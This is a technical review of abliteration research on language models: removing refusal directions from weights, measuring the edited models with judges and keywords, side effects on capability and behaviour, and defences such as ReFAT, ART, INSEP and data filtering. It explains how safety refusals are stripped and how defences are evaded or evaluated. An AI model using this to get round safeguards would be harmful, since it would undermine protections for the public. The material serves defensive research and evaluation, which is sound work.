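In this study, "harder to edit" means that more refusals remained after 100 attempts with a KL of at most 0.1. An attacker could make more attempts or allow a higher KL. Young tested eight abliterated models that other people had published, and four refused less than the study's best edit of the same model. A public version of Qwen3.8 refused 1.4% of the prompts, compared with 14.0% for the study's best edit, and one of Olmo 3.1 refused 0.7%, compared with 10.8%. These public models diverged more from the originals, but their average test scores changed by less than a percentage point.

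The KL limit also affected the methods unequally. In all eight ARA searches on the larger models, some edit above the limit left fewer refusals than the selected one, compared with 15 of the 24 direction-based searches. Young checked other limits using keyword counts on the search prompts. For the direction-based methods, the differences between older and newer models kept the same sign at every limit from 0.1 to 1.0 in the four larger pairs. In three of those pairs, the choice of limit affected whether ARA lost less effectiveness than the direction-based methods on the newer model.

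### How much of the difference is luck?

The search is partly random, so running it again can produce a different edit. Young repeated all ten searches on the small pair with a second random seed, and refusal rates changed by a median of 9.4 percentage points and by as much as 25.2. After ARA, the newer model's refusal rate was 14.2 points higher than the older one's with the first seed and equal to it with the second.

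From these repeats, Young estimated that one search has a standard deviation of 9.2 points. The difference between two independent searches has a standard deviation of $9.2\sqrt{2}$, or about 13 points, so a difference of less than about 26 points (two standard deviations) could easily be due to chance. Only five of the 16 comparisons on the larger pairs exceeded that: two for Qwen, two for OLMo and one for Gemma.

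Random variation may also depend on how often a model refuses. A refusal rate of 2%, for example, can't fall by 9 points. Under an alternative assumption, the standard deviation at refusal rate $p$ is about $0.83\,p(1-p)$, which is 21 points at 50% but 4 at 5%. Under that assumption, only one comparison exceeded twice its standard deviation, the rise from 3.6% to 65.0% for MPOA on OLMo. Ten repeats were too few to show which assumption is better, and neither estimate comes from the larger models.

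This uncertainty matters most for ARA, because each larger model had only one ARA run and ARA's class has no other methods to average with. The tool also had to recompute each ARA edit before saving it. On four models, it used different hardware for this than for the search, and the number of refusals changed by 5 to 9 out of 100. The saved Gemma 4 model, which refused 0.6% of the test prompts, had a KL of 0.107, slightly above the cap.

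### Keyword counts on edited models

Across the 42 edited models in the main comparison, keyword counts for the first 100 tokens were on average only 0.5 points higher than WildGuard's refusal rates. Young had expected keyword matching to miss refusals on edited models. In one unreviewed comparison, it had found 3 to 5 refusals per 100 prompts, while a judge model found more than 33.

The two measures differed by an average of 7.0 points per model. The difference was statistically significant for 25 models. Keyword matching gave the higher count for 14 of these and the lower count for 11. These errors cancel out in an average, but they can change which of two models looks safer.

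When keyword matching searched the whole reply, its refusal rate was 8.4 percentage points higher than WildGuard's, mainly because long answers often contain warnings near the end. The two methods disagreed on 28% of the 40,824 replies, which is more than this gap suggests. Keyword matching counted 7,503 replies as refusals that WildGuard did not, and WildGuard counted 4,059 that keyword matching did not. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.73 for the unedited models but 0.39 for the edited ones.

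The tool chooses its edits by keyword count, so these errors can also affect which model the tester evaluates. On the search prompts, ARA left an average of 20.3 more refusals per 100 on the newer models of the four larger pairs than on the older ones. On the 972 test prompts, the average difference measured with WildGuard was only about one percentage point. The two tests used different prompts and detectors, so keyword errors are only one possible explanation for the smaller gap.

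### Can the judge be trusted on edited models?

Young didn't have people label any replies, so the results can't show whether WildGuard or keyword matching was right when they disagreed. A second judge model agreed well with WildGuard (kappa 0.82), but both could make the same mistakes.

A judge may be unreliable on unfamiliar replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges with good validation scores often did much worse on replies from other models or replies to adversarial prompts, and that many were close to random guessing on some models. Changing the score threshold for calling a reply harmful did not solve the problem.

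*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) compared automated refusal counts with human labels on original and edited models. Two annotators labelled replies to ten prompts from ten original models and their ablated versions, and agreed on 195 of the 200 replies. GPT-5's refusal counts per model had a correlation of about 0.98 with the human counts, compared with 0.75 for phrase matching. Phrase matching tended to count too many refusals because harmless answers often included disclaimers.

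This is encouraging for strong judges, but it doesn't validate WildGuard, which Agnihotri and colleagues did not test. They also compared totals rather than individual replies, and a judge can get the total right while mislabelling many replies. Using a model to judge its own output worked poorly. SmolLM2 and GLM-4 labelled nearly all their own families' replies to harmful prompts as refusals, including some that GPT-5 did not.

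WildGuard could be particularly unreliable on the OLMo pair, where Young found the largest direction-based effect. The same institute developed WildGuard and both OLMo models, and the models' training data included about 50,000 prompts from the dataset used to train WildGuard. When measured with the second judge, from the Qwen family, the newer OLMo model still refused 32.3 points more after direction-based edits, compared with 36.9 when measured with WildGuard.

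## What else changes when refusals are removed?

Most edited models score about as well as the originals on tests of knowledge and reasoning, but a few edits have done serious damage. An edit can also change how a model behaves on tasks that the original never refused. Capability tests measure whether answers are correct, so they can miss this change.

### Scores on general tests

The claim that ablation barely affects other abilities comes from Arditi and colleagues, who compared edited and original models on MMLU, GSM8K (mathematics problems) and ARC (school science questions). For the largest model in each of their five families (7 to 72 billion parameters), no score changed by more than 1.5 percentage points.

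*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) tested six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 MMLU questions, using ablation of a random direction as a control. Ablating the refusal direction changed accuracy by between −2.1 and +0.7 points, compared with between −0.6 and +0.5 for a random direction. An accuracy of 75% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so even the largest drop could be noise.

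The exception is TruthfulQA, which asks questions that have a popular but wrong answer, such as whether juice fasts detoxify the body. Scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points on all five large models that Arditi and colleagues tested. An abliterated copy of Qwen3.5 27B with about 216,000 downloads shows a similar pattern. It scored 83.8% on MMLU, compared with 84.4% for the original, but its score on the single-answer version of TruthfulQA was 34.5%, compared with 40.3%. The edited model got 47 fewer of that version's 817 questions right.

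Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss. A model may use some of the same features to reject false beliefs and to refuse requests. Alternatively, the edit might make the model more likely to agree with popular opinion. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

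### Edits that do serious damage

Young's 2025 comparison of abliteration tools found a much larger loss. One tool searches over many versions of the edit, and the other two make a single pass. The table gives GSM8K accuracy in percent.

| Model | Original | Search-based tool | Single-pass tool A | Single-pass tool B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.6 | 40.1 | 43.6 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.5 | 48.4 | 47.6 | 48.3 |
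| Yi 1.5 9B | 70.9 | 52.1 | 72.4 | 70.5 |

The search-based edit lowered Yi's mathematics score by 18.8 points, far more than the margin of error of about 2.7 points on each score. Young suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning may overlap inside the model. But the other two tools left Yi's mathematics intact, so overlap alone would not explain the loss. The single-pass edits may also have removed fewer refusals. Young reports remaining refusals only for the search-based tool, so we can't tell which tool does less damage for the same reduction in refusals. Each edited model came from a single run.

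In Young's later comparison of older and newer releases, the average change across five capability tests ranged from −4.2 to +0.9 points for the 42 models in the main comparison. The worst result came from a separate experiment on Gemma 4 31B, where a method corrected for output normalisation lowered the five-test average by 21.4 points. The score on HumanEval, which tests whether a model can write short programs, fell by 53.0 points. MMLU-Pro, which tests general knowledge, fell by only 9.7, so a tester who checked only general knowledge would have missed most of the damage. First-token KL divergence wasn't a reliable warning either, since the study's two largest losses came from edits within the KL cap.

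Claims of severe damage and of almost none can therefore both be true, even of the same model. Yi lost 18.8 points on GSM8K with one tool and gained 1.5 with another. None of the main edits to Gemma 4 lowered its average by more than 4.2 points, but the corrected edit lowered it by about five times as much. The strongest evidence that removing refusals does little damage comes from plain ablations and multiple-choice tests. It applies less to automated searches, or to tasks such as mathematics and coding, where one early mistake can make the whole answer wrong.

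### Can ablation improve a model?

Kuo and colleagues tested the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B and its SEAM and TAR versions before and after a single pre-selected edit. They used MMLU and Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and scored the Alpaca replies with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording matches a reference answer in the same order. The table gives the change in each score, in points.

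| Version | Change on Alpaca | Change on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | −1.0 |
| SEAM | +3.8 | −1.5 |
| TAR | −7.3 | +1.0 |

Scores fell in three of the six comparisons and rose in the other three. Kuo and colleagues suggest that safety training can disturb representations the model needs for harmless tasks, and that editing the model to undo some of this training can restore the lost ability.

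The MMLU results give this idea little support. TAR had lowered the model's score by 20.6 points, and ablation recovered only one of them. Ablation lowered the SEAM model's score further. The Alpaca gains fit the idea better, but fewer refusals can't explain the ordinary model's 2.9-point gain, because it had refused only 0.1% of the harmless instructions before ablation. ROUGE-L measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, so a change in style or length could raise the score without making the answers better.

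One clear benefit of ablation for ordinary users is that it reduces over-refusal. On 350 harmless prompts, Young found significantly fewer refusals in 41 of the 42 edited models. The exception was the Gemma 4 edit that had also failed to reduce refusals of harmful prompts. A user may reasonably find a model that refuses fewer harmless prompts more useful than the original, even if its test scores are slightly lower.

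### Compliance and competence

A model that complies with a harmful request may still give a useless answer. In *Ablating Safety*, Isaac and Gervais (2026) projected out a refusal direction at run time in three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. As mentioned earlier, unsafe compliance rose from 0.10 to 0.47, but a security score, measured on a different set of prompts, rose only from 0.46 to 0.50.

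The security score covers 30 legitimate defensive tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code. The unsafe compliance score is the share of replies to ten harmful requests that contain procedural language and don't refuse. Across the three models, it rose from 0.10 to 0.47, or from three of 30 replies to 14. Nobody checked whether those replies would have worked, so the experiment measured competence only on the defensive tasks.

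Removing refusals also had little room to improve the security score, because the models mostly failed the defensive tasks by doing them badly, not by refusing them. The unedited models refused only 17% of these tasks, and the edited ones refused 11%. If refused tasks scored zero, the unedited models averaged about 0.55 on the tasks they attempted. Answering another 6% of tasks equally well would add only about 0.03 to the score, close to the observed rise of 0.04.

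As a control, projecting out a random direction reduced refusals of the defensive tasks by the same amount as projecting out the refusal direction and gave a security score of 0.47, but left unsafe compliance at 0.10. The effect on harmful requests was therefore specific to the refusal direction, but the small effect on security work may not have been. In a pilot with fewer prompts, the same kind of projection lowered the security scores of all three Qwen models by 0.08 to 0.12. The largest model's score fell from 0.61 to 0.53 in the pilot but rose from 0.39 to 0.54 in the main experiment, so whether the score rose or fell depended on the tasks.

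Training small LoRA adapters on separate examples of authorised security work did improve performance. It raised the average score to 0.87 and unsafe compliance to only 0.13. This suggests that a developer who wants a better security assistant would gain more from teaching the model the task than from removing its refusals. However, the scores come from matching answers against a rubric, and the training examples were synthetic.

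It would be a mistake to conclude that removing refusals adds little risk. The chance that a harmful request gets a correct answer is roughly

$$P(\text{correct answer}) = P(\text{answers}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{answers})$$

Suppose a model answers 10% of harmful requests and gets half of those answers right, for an overall success rate of 5%. If an edit makes it answer every request with the same accuracy, the rate rises to 50%, although the model is no more competent. A weaker model that also answers 10% of requests but is right only 2% of the time would go from 0.2% to 2%. Both rates rise tenfold, but the stronger model gives far more help. Consistent with this, a study Young cites found that abliterated code models complied with requests to insert vulnerabilities, but model size limited how often they succeeded.

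The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same once the model complies. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measures how far that holds for jailbreaks. If $U_0$ is the accuracy of the original model, without the added refusals, and $U_1$ is its accuracy when a jailbreak gets it to answer, the tax is

$$\frac{U_0 - U_1}{U_0}$$

Researchers can safely measure how a jailbreak affects a model's accuracy by making the model refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, and then jailbreaking it. Young reports that accuracy fell by up to 92% in work that used this method.

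*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's closed Claude models, using five biology benchmarks. More capable models lost less performance, although the loss tended to persist on tasks that required a lot of reasoning. The paper concludes that developers shouldn't count on this loss when they argue that a model is safe. Both studies concern prompts, which can distract a model or force it into an awkward format. Editing the weights doesn't change the prompt, so edited models' scores on ordinary tests are a better guide to how much the edit harms performance.

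### A task that nobody refuses

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) looked for changes in behaviour where refusal played no visible part. Two original models and their abliterated copies acted as the research director of a fund and predicted whether a share would rise or fall over the coming week. The test covered 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks, from March to July 2026. Each model gave five answers for each company and week, which made 5,400 answers per model and 21,600 in all.

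The original models were Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B, and the same publisher had abliterated both. Each original and its abliterated copy received the same stored analyst briefs, debate transcript and prompt, and ran on the same software at the same numerical precision. The original models never refused in their 10,800 decisions. The table shows how the abliterated copies differed.

| Measure | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 30B |
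|---|---|---|
| Predictions that the share would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Choice of a one-week horizon | −0.2 points | −42.0 points |
| Length of self-critique | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words of self-critique | −0.95 | −2.17 |
| Concessive words per 100 words of self-critique | +1.39 | +1.00 |

Both edited models were more optimistic, with 95% intervals of 8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma and 5.0 to 9.7 for Qwen. Fafuła had registered a prediction of this in advance. Fafuła could not properly test another prediction, that the edited models would report very low confidence less often, because none of the four models reported it in more than 0.2% of decisions. The result for uncertainty words is exploratory because Fafuła finalized the word list only after the run.

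Weekly share movements are close to random. If no model can predict them, a stable difference between two models that read the same evidence reflects inclination rather than skill. A rising market can't explain the difference, because both versions saw the same market and the gap also appeared in falling weeks, at 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen. No version beat buying and holding the shares.

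Loss of ability is an unlikely explanation. Every answer was in the required format, and Qwen followed the detailed instructions equally well before and after the edit. Gemma's answers became somewhat less specific. The share that named a concrete price or level at which its conclusion would change fell from 95% to 85%.

Stated confidence was a poor guide to how consistently a model answered. The edited Gemma's stated confidence was slightly lower than the original's, but its five answers to the same question agreed about as often. Each of the four models gave the same answer all five times for 91% to 95% of questions.

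The task is weaker evidence about disposition in general. Fafuła used one role, in Polish, and the extra optimism could be a broader tendency to be positive or agreeable. The models also didn't decide how much money to invest, so predicting a rise wasn't the same as taking a risk.

The study tested only two edited models. Its intervals come from resampling the 18 weeks, so they show how stable the difference is for these models, not how abliteration affects models in general. If an edit were equally likely to push optimism up or down, two models would move in the same direction half the time. The design isolates the difference between an original model and its published variant, but it can't show that removing refusal caused that difference, because Fafuła didn't test an edit that removed a random direction and the publisher's exact procedure isn't fully public.

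Anyone who compares a downloaded variant with its original could mistake a packaging problem for an effect of the edit. Fafuła abandoned a pilot because its two models had been compressed with different tools. In the main study, the abliterated Gemma came with an outdated chat template, the file that arranges a conversation into model input. The template garbled the instructions, so Fafuła discarded all the answers from that model and collected them again.

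### Why unrelated behaviour might change

The refusal direction probably represents more than refusal. Suppose a later layer reads some other feature, such as caution about losses, along a direction $c$. Ablation changes that reading to

$$c \cdot h' = c \cdot h - (c \cdot r)(r \cdot h)$$

The reading stays the same if $c$ is perpendicular to $r$. Otherwise, it changes by their overlap multiplied by the amount of $r$ in the original vector. In the earlier toy example, with $r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (5, 0)$, a feature along $(1, 0)$ drops from 5 to 3.2, while one along $(0.8, -0.6)$ stays at 4. A feature that overlaps negatively with $r$ would rise. The same kind of edit could therefore raise confidence in one model and lower it in another, but nobody has measured these overlaps in the models that Fafuła tested.

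The estimated refusal direction probably overlaps with other features, because the difference in means includes any systematic difference between the two sets of prompts. *Surgical Refusal Ablation* (2026) similarly attributes side effects to capability and style features mixed into the estimated direction.

Fafuła argues that the edit can't simply have released opinions that the original model was holding back, because the original never refused the task. This may not follow, because a model can answer while $r \cdot h$ is well above zero, as long as it stays below the level that triggers a refusal. If the direction partly represents danger, as Arditi and colleagues allow, a weak danger signal might also make a model's answers about a falling share price more cautious. Removing that signal would then make the answers more optimistic without any change in refusals. A first check would be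 to measure $r \cdot h$ on the share-price prompts. If it is close to zero throughout, this explanation fails, and the optimism must come from some other difference between the two sets of weights.

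## Can a model keep its refusals after a weight edit?

Some models keep most of their refusals under the weight edits that researchers have tried on them. Most of their defences either train the model to refuse without the refusal direction or make that direction harder to estimate. Results vary widely between models, and several defences score well on safety partly because they damage the model. Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data instead limits what the model can reveal once its refusals are gone.

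### Training refusals to survive ablation

A developer can ablate the refusal direction during training and teach the model to refuse anyway. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) introduces a method of this kind called ReFAT. Whenever the model reads a harmful request $x$ in training, ReFAT removes the refusal direction from the residual stream and trains the model to give the refusal $y$ all the same:

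$$L(\theta) = -\log p_\theta\big(y \mid x,\; h \to h - r\,(r \cdot h)\big)$$

The refusal direction shifts as the weights change, so ReFAT recomputes it every few steps from fresh samples of harmful and harmless requests. After training, the model runs without ablation. Young reports that ReFAT cut the success rate of ablation on Llama 3 8B from 53% to 10%. A related method, DeepRefusal, randomly ablates the direction during fine-tuning so that the model learns to rebuild its refusal. Young reports that this reduced attack success by about 95%.

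ART, short for abliteration-resistant tuning, simulates the weight edit itself. Kuo and colleagues designed it as an addition to safeguards such as TAR and SEAM. During training, it tries an edit at each layer and keeps the one that most lowers the model's loss on harmful answers. Let $\tilde\theta$ be the edited weights, $y^-$ a harmful answer and $y^+$ a refusal. Leaving out a small constant, ART minimises

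$$-\gamma_1 \log L_{\tilde\theta}(y^-) + \gamma_2\, L_\theta(y^+)$$

The first term raises the edited model's loss on harmful answers, and the second keeps the unedited model refusing. Like TAR, ART calculates the first term's gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original weights.

Kuo and colleagues tested ART on Gemma 3 1B, alone and on top of the other two safeguards. The table shows, in percent, the attack success rate of ablation on BeaverTails and the share of harmless instructions that the unattacked model refused.

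| Version | Ablation, without ART | Ablation, with ART | Over-refusal, without ART | Over-refusal, with ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93 | 49 | 0.0 | 11.0 |
| SEAM | 80 | 64 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| TAR | 76 | 55 | 13.5 | 5.0 |

ART nearly halved the success of ablation on the ordinary model, but that model then refused one in nine harmless instructions, up from none. ART reduced these refusals when added to TAR. The quality of replies to harmless instructions barely fell in the ordinary model and rose slightly in the other two.

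These gains are real, but most of the problem remains. The ordinary Gemma model answered 6% of the harmful requests before any attack, so 49% is still about eight times as many. On Llama 3.1 8B, adding ART to TAR lowered the success rate of ablation from 83.0% to 67.0% and of fine-tuning from 50.4% to 43.0%. Kuo and colleagues conclude that none of the defences they tested restores the safety of an unattacked model.

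Training of this kind may also move the refusal direction instead of making it unnecessary. Young cites a study of a 7-billion-parameter model in which adversarial safety training moved refusal to an earlier layer, where it still occupied only a few dimensions. An attacker who estimated the direction again might find it there.

### Spreading refusal over a longer reply

Extended-Refusal fine-tunes a model to give longer refusals, which spreads the refusal signal over many tokens. According to Young, ablation then lowered refusal rates by at most 10%, compared with 70–80% in models without this training.

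The standard attack estimates its direction from a single position, the last token of the prompt. That estimate could miss any part of the refusal signal that arises later, while the model is writing its reply. Brugere and colleagues surveyed earlier evaluations and found that Extended-Refusal's developers had tested it on only three models, against one ablation attack, and had compared it with no competing defences. The developers also measured success by the refusal rate. The result shows that longer refusals can withstand the usual estimate of the direction, but it doesn't show that they can withstand an estimate designed for longer refusals.

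### Misleading the estimate

A developer can also corrupt the attacker's measurement of the refusal mechanism without changing the mechanism itself. *Decoy Direction Optimization* adds a strong artificial signal to neurons in the MLP blocks. The attacker's difference in means then points mostly at the decoy, so ablating that direction leaves refusal in place.

A simplified case shows how this could work. Let $a$ be the direction that really carries refusal and $d$ a decoy direction perpendicular to it. Suppose that at the layer where the attacker measures, the harmful and harmless averages differ by 1 unit along $a$ and 9 along $d$. The estimated direction is

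$$r = \frac{a + 9d}{\sqrt{82}}, \qquad r \cdot a = \frac{1}{\sqrt{82}} \approx 0.11$$

If another layer writes 1 unit along $a$ alone, projecting out $r$ leaves $1 - 0.11^2 \approx 0.99$ of it. The attacker's edit therefore hardly affects refusal, even though $r$ separates the two sets of prompts very well.

Young reports that decoys reduced the success of an automated editing tool on Llama 3 8B from 88.7% to 18%. The same review describes a more unusual defence, decoy hardening, which lets the attacker remove the refusals but makes the model answer most hazardous requests with false information. Someone who can't check the answers might not notice. The false answers would frustrate an attacker, but they could also mislead a researcher who had removed the refusals for a legitimate reason.

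AMRA replaces the activations linked to refusal with random substitutes, called aliases, and adjusts the parts of the model that use them so that the model can still refuse. It calculates these changes directly, without gradient training.

All of these methods depend on the attacker estimating a direction. Young notes that they may become less useful if attackers switch to edits that don't need one, such as Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA).

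### Making harmful and harmless requests hard to separate

Brugere and colleagues propose INSEP, a defence that weakens the signal an attacker uses to estimate the refusal direction. It trains the model so that harmful and harmless prompts have similar components along that direction, while the model still refuses the harmful prompts and answers the rest.

Let $p(x) = r \cdot h(x)$ be the component of a prompt's activation along $r$. With $A$ the harmful prompts and $B$ the harmless ones, separability at a layer is the squared gap between the two mean components, divided by the sum of their variances:

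$$d = \frac{(\bar p_A - \bar p_B)^2}{\mathrm{Var}_A(p) + \mathrm{Var}_B(p)}$$

Suppose the harmful prompts have a mean of 5 and a variance of 1.5, and the harmless ones a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5. Then $d = 4^2/2 = 8$. If training moves the means to 3.2 and 2.8 without changing the variances, $d$ falls to $0.4^2/2 = 0.08$. The model can't lower $d$ just by shrinking all its activations. Halving them in the original example gives $2^2/0.5$, which is still 8.

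It would be easy to reduce separability by making the model unable to recognise harmful requests at all, but then it would stop refusing them. INSEP's training loss therefore has three more terms:

$$L = \lambda_d\,\frac{d(\theta)}{d(\theta_0)} + \lambda_r R + \lambda_c C + \lambda_p P$$

$R$ preserves the original model's refusals, $C$ preserves its answers to harmless prompts, and $P$ trains the model to refuse even after a prefilled opening such as "Sure, here is". At each step, INSEP also trains on the prompts that are easiest to separate at that point.

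On Llama 3.2 1B, a random harmful prompt originally lay further along the refusal direction than a random harmless one 99.7% of the time. After INSEP, this fell to 48.8%, about chance. But a different direction, which accounts for how the activations vary, still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones 99.9% of the time. The defended model could therefore still distinguish the two, which it must do to refuse.

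An attacker might instead ablate the direction that best separates the prompts. Brugere and colleagues tested this and measured harm with a StrongREJECT classifier. On the undefended model, ablating this direction was less effective than ablating the usual refusal direction, with a score of 0.395 compared with 0.540. On the INSEP model, the scores were 0.036 and 0.032. The direction already separated the prompts in the undefended model's first layer, so it probably reflects what the prompts are about more than the decision to refuse.

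Reducing separability accounts for only part of INSEP's protection. After plain ablation, Qwen 2.5 7B had a harm score of 0.801 without a defence and 0.052 with the full method. When Brugere and colleagues removed the separability term and chose training prompts at random, the score was 0.430. The terms for refusals, harmless answers and prefilled openings therefore produced about half of the improvement on their own.

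### Seven defences against five attacks

Developers have mostly tested these defences against one ablation attack each, using different models and measures. Brugere and colleagues ran INSEP and six other defences on the same eight chat models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The six were ReFAT, ART, AMRA and the broader defences LAT, Booster and RR. RR scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material.

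Four of the five attacks edit the weights: plain ablation, the affine edit, an attack that removes several directions (SOM), and an automated tool that searches over many edits. The fifth attack is prefilling. To separate each defence's effect from chance, the team trained each defence three times per model and repeated three of the weight edits with different samples of prompts. This gave 33 measurements of harm for each combination of defence and model.

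A low harm score can come from a model that writes nonsense or refuses everything, so they combined harm with usefulness in one composite score:

$$(1 - H) \times \min(\text{coherence},\ \text{directness},\ 1 - \text{over-refusal}) \times \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\text{MMLU}}{\text{MMLU}_0}\right)$$

$H$ is the average harm over the five attacks. Coherence is the share of replies that are well-formed text, and directness is the share that try to answer the question. The last factor is the share of the undefended model's MMLU accuracy that the defended model keeps. The minimum in the middle stops a good score on one kind of behaviour from hiding a bad score on another.

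The results in the table are averages over the eight models, or seven for AMRA, which didn't fit Phi-4's design. The worst-case composite uses the harm from the most successful attack instead of the average harm. The last column counts the models on which a defence's ordinary composite was lower than the undefended model's.

| Version | Mean harm | Mean composite | Worst-case composite | Models below undefended |
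|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 | 0 |
| RR | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 | 3 |
| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 | 2 |
| LAT | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 | 2 |
| Booster | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 | 3 |
| Undefended | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 | – |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 | 5 |
| AMRA | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 | 4 |

INSEP had the highest mean composite on every model. Each of the other defences scored below the undefended model on at least two models, so a developer who adopted one without testing it could make a model worse. INSEP's composite also fell the least when the attacker could choose the best attack, dropping by 7% compared with 58% for LAT.

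INSEP had some weaknesses. On Mistral 7B, its harm scores ranged from 0.231 to 0.373 across the attacks, and RR slightly beat it on the worst-case composite (0.581 to 0.559). On Phi-4, INSEP refused about 22% of harmless prompts, compared with 10% for the undefended model.

### Low harm from a broken model

AMRA's results on Qwen 2.5 7B show why harm alone is a poor guide. Its average harm was only 0.063, the lowest of any defence on that model. But only 52.7% of its replies tried to answer the question, which was the lowest of its three behaviour scores, and its MMLU accuracy was 0.663, compared with 0.782 without the defence. The composite is

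$$(1 - 0.063) \times 0.527 \times \frac{0.663}{0.782} \approx 0.42$$

Without a defense, the model's average harm was 0.504, eight times as high as with AMRA, but its composite was also higher, at 0.47. AMRA's low harm on this model therefore came largely from damaging it. The composite's standard error across the three training runs was almost 0.2, so some runs were probably damaged much less than others.

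Brugere and colleagues found that wherever another defence had a lower harm score than INSEP on a given model, the model had degraded. With LAT, Llama 3.2 1B had a harm score of 0.003 but refused 87% of harmless prompts. With AMRA, Gemma 2 2B had a harm score of 0.007, but only 17% of its replies addressed the question.

ART damaged Llama 3.2 1B more subtly. When asked how to hack into a company's network, the model replied that it wasn't sure what the user wanted but was happy to help. Brugere and colleagues found 163 evasive replies like this one in a sample of 500 harmful prompts. When they followed up with a second request, the model never complied, and in 159 cases it repeated the evasion word for word. It may have learned to evade because ART trains the edited model to be bad at producing harmful answers, which doesn't require it to refuse. The model also gave similar replies to some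 harmless questions.

The composite also reflects a judgement about how much coherence matters relative to harm. All else being equal, a harmless model that makes sense only half the time scores about the same as a working model with an average harm of 0.5. The incoherent model is safer for the public, though few developers would release it. Readers who care mainly about misuse may also want to check the harm column, where AMRA comes second.

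### How far to trust the ranking

Brugere and colleagues designed INSEP, the composite score and the comparison, and they wrote their own versions of ReFAT, ART and AMRA because no public code existed. This matters most for ReFAT, which did worse in their tests than no defence, even against plain ablation (average harm of 0.643 compared with 0.455). That result is hard to reconcile with the fall from 53% to 10% that Young reports for Llama 3 8B. The method may not carry over to other models, or their version may not reproduce it faithfully.

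The test also seems to have been unfair to ART on most of the models. ART's published learning rate was meant for training all the weights, and Brugere and colleagues say it under-trains the small adapter they used. They raised the rate on two models, and there ART cut the harm after plain ablation from 0.452 to 0.027 (Llama 3.2 1B) and from 0.801 to 0.160 (Qwen 2.5 7B). They kept the published rate on the other six, and on five of those the harm was higher with ART than without it. ART's average score therefore probably understates how well it can work.

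Better settings also helped the other defences. In a separate search on Qwen 2.5 7B, Brugere and colleagues trained 100 versions of each of five defences. The best composite scores were 0.763 for RR, 0.743 for AMRA and 0.730 for ART. Each came from a single training run, and all were below the 0.865 that INSEP scored with its default settings.

The tuned RR model also shows that tuning against some attacks can leave a model vulnerable to a similar one. The search measured safety only against the affine edit and prefilling, where the selected version had harm scores of 0.018 and 0.013. Its score rose to 0.824 under plain ablation, the simplest attack, which differs from the affine edit mainly in omitting an offset. The automated tool, the most sophisticated attack, scored only 0.011 on the same model, so a tester who relied on it would have missed the almost complete failure under plain ablation.

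The attacks may also be too weak a test of INSEP, because they estimate the refusal direction from prompts that largely overlap with those INSEP trained on. In a smaller test on Llama 3.2 1B, an attacker who used a separate set of prompts still achieved only 0.033, compared with 0.489 on the undefended model, which suggests the overlap isn't decisive. Searching over more token positions mattered more. INSEP trains at the last token of the prompt, and an attacker who could choose among the last five raised its worst-case harm to 0.328. A version trained on all five positions reduced this to 0.133 but needed more than three times as many training steps.

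More importantly, no attacker in the study optimised a new direction against the defended model, the way Wollschläger and colleagues did against ordinary models. The automated tool searched only over edits built on the difference in means, so the results don't cover ARA either. Brugere and colleagues claim only that INSEP makes attacks that estimate a direction harder. The grid also leaves out harmful fine-tuning, which defeated INSEP in the earlier comparison.

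### Filtering the pretraining data

All of these defences try to preserve refusals in a model that still has the knowledge to answer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to keep that knowledge out of the model. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, and for some of the models they first removed text related to biological threats from the data.

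Their filter has two stages. The first searches each document for terms on a blocklist, and more than 90% of documents pass without further review. The second uses a small language model to judge whether each remaining document is about dangerous biology or merely shares vocabulary with it. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the blocklist had caught, about 8% to 9% of the data.

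O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with WMDP's biology questions, which test knowledge related to biological weapons without being dangerous themselves. Ordinary multiple-choice scores were misleading because always choosing the longest answer was right 46% of the time. So they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a test in which the model doesn't see the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the added test, and showed no clear loss of general ability.

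The filtered models also resisted relearning during up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. That is more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, the method labeled RR in the grid.

This barrier is still modest in absolute terms, since each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, and someone who can run 10,000 steps can run more. O'Brien and colleagues think the data may be harder to get than the computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and an attacker would need more dangerous material, which is probably harder to collect.

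The filtering experiments did not include refusal-direction ablation, and the filtered models had no refusal training for it to undo. The case for filtering as a defence against weight edits is therefore an inference, made because projecting a direction out of the weights can't add facts the model never learned. A merge could add them, but only from a suitably related model. Averaging a filtered model with an unfiltered one trained separately from scratch would probably produce a useless model, because the two don't descend from the same base model. But if someone fine-tuned the filtered model on the missing material and published the result, others could merge with that.

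### What filtering leaves open

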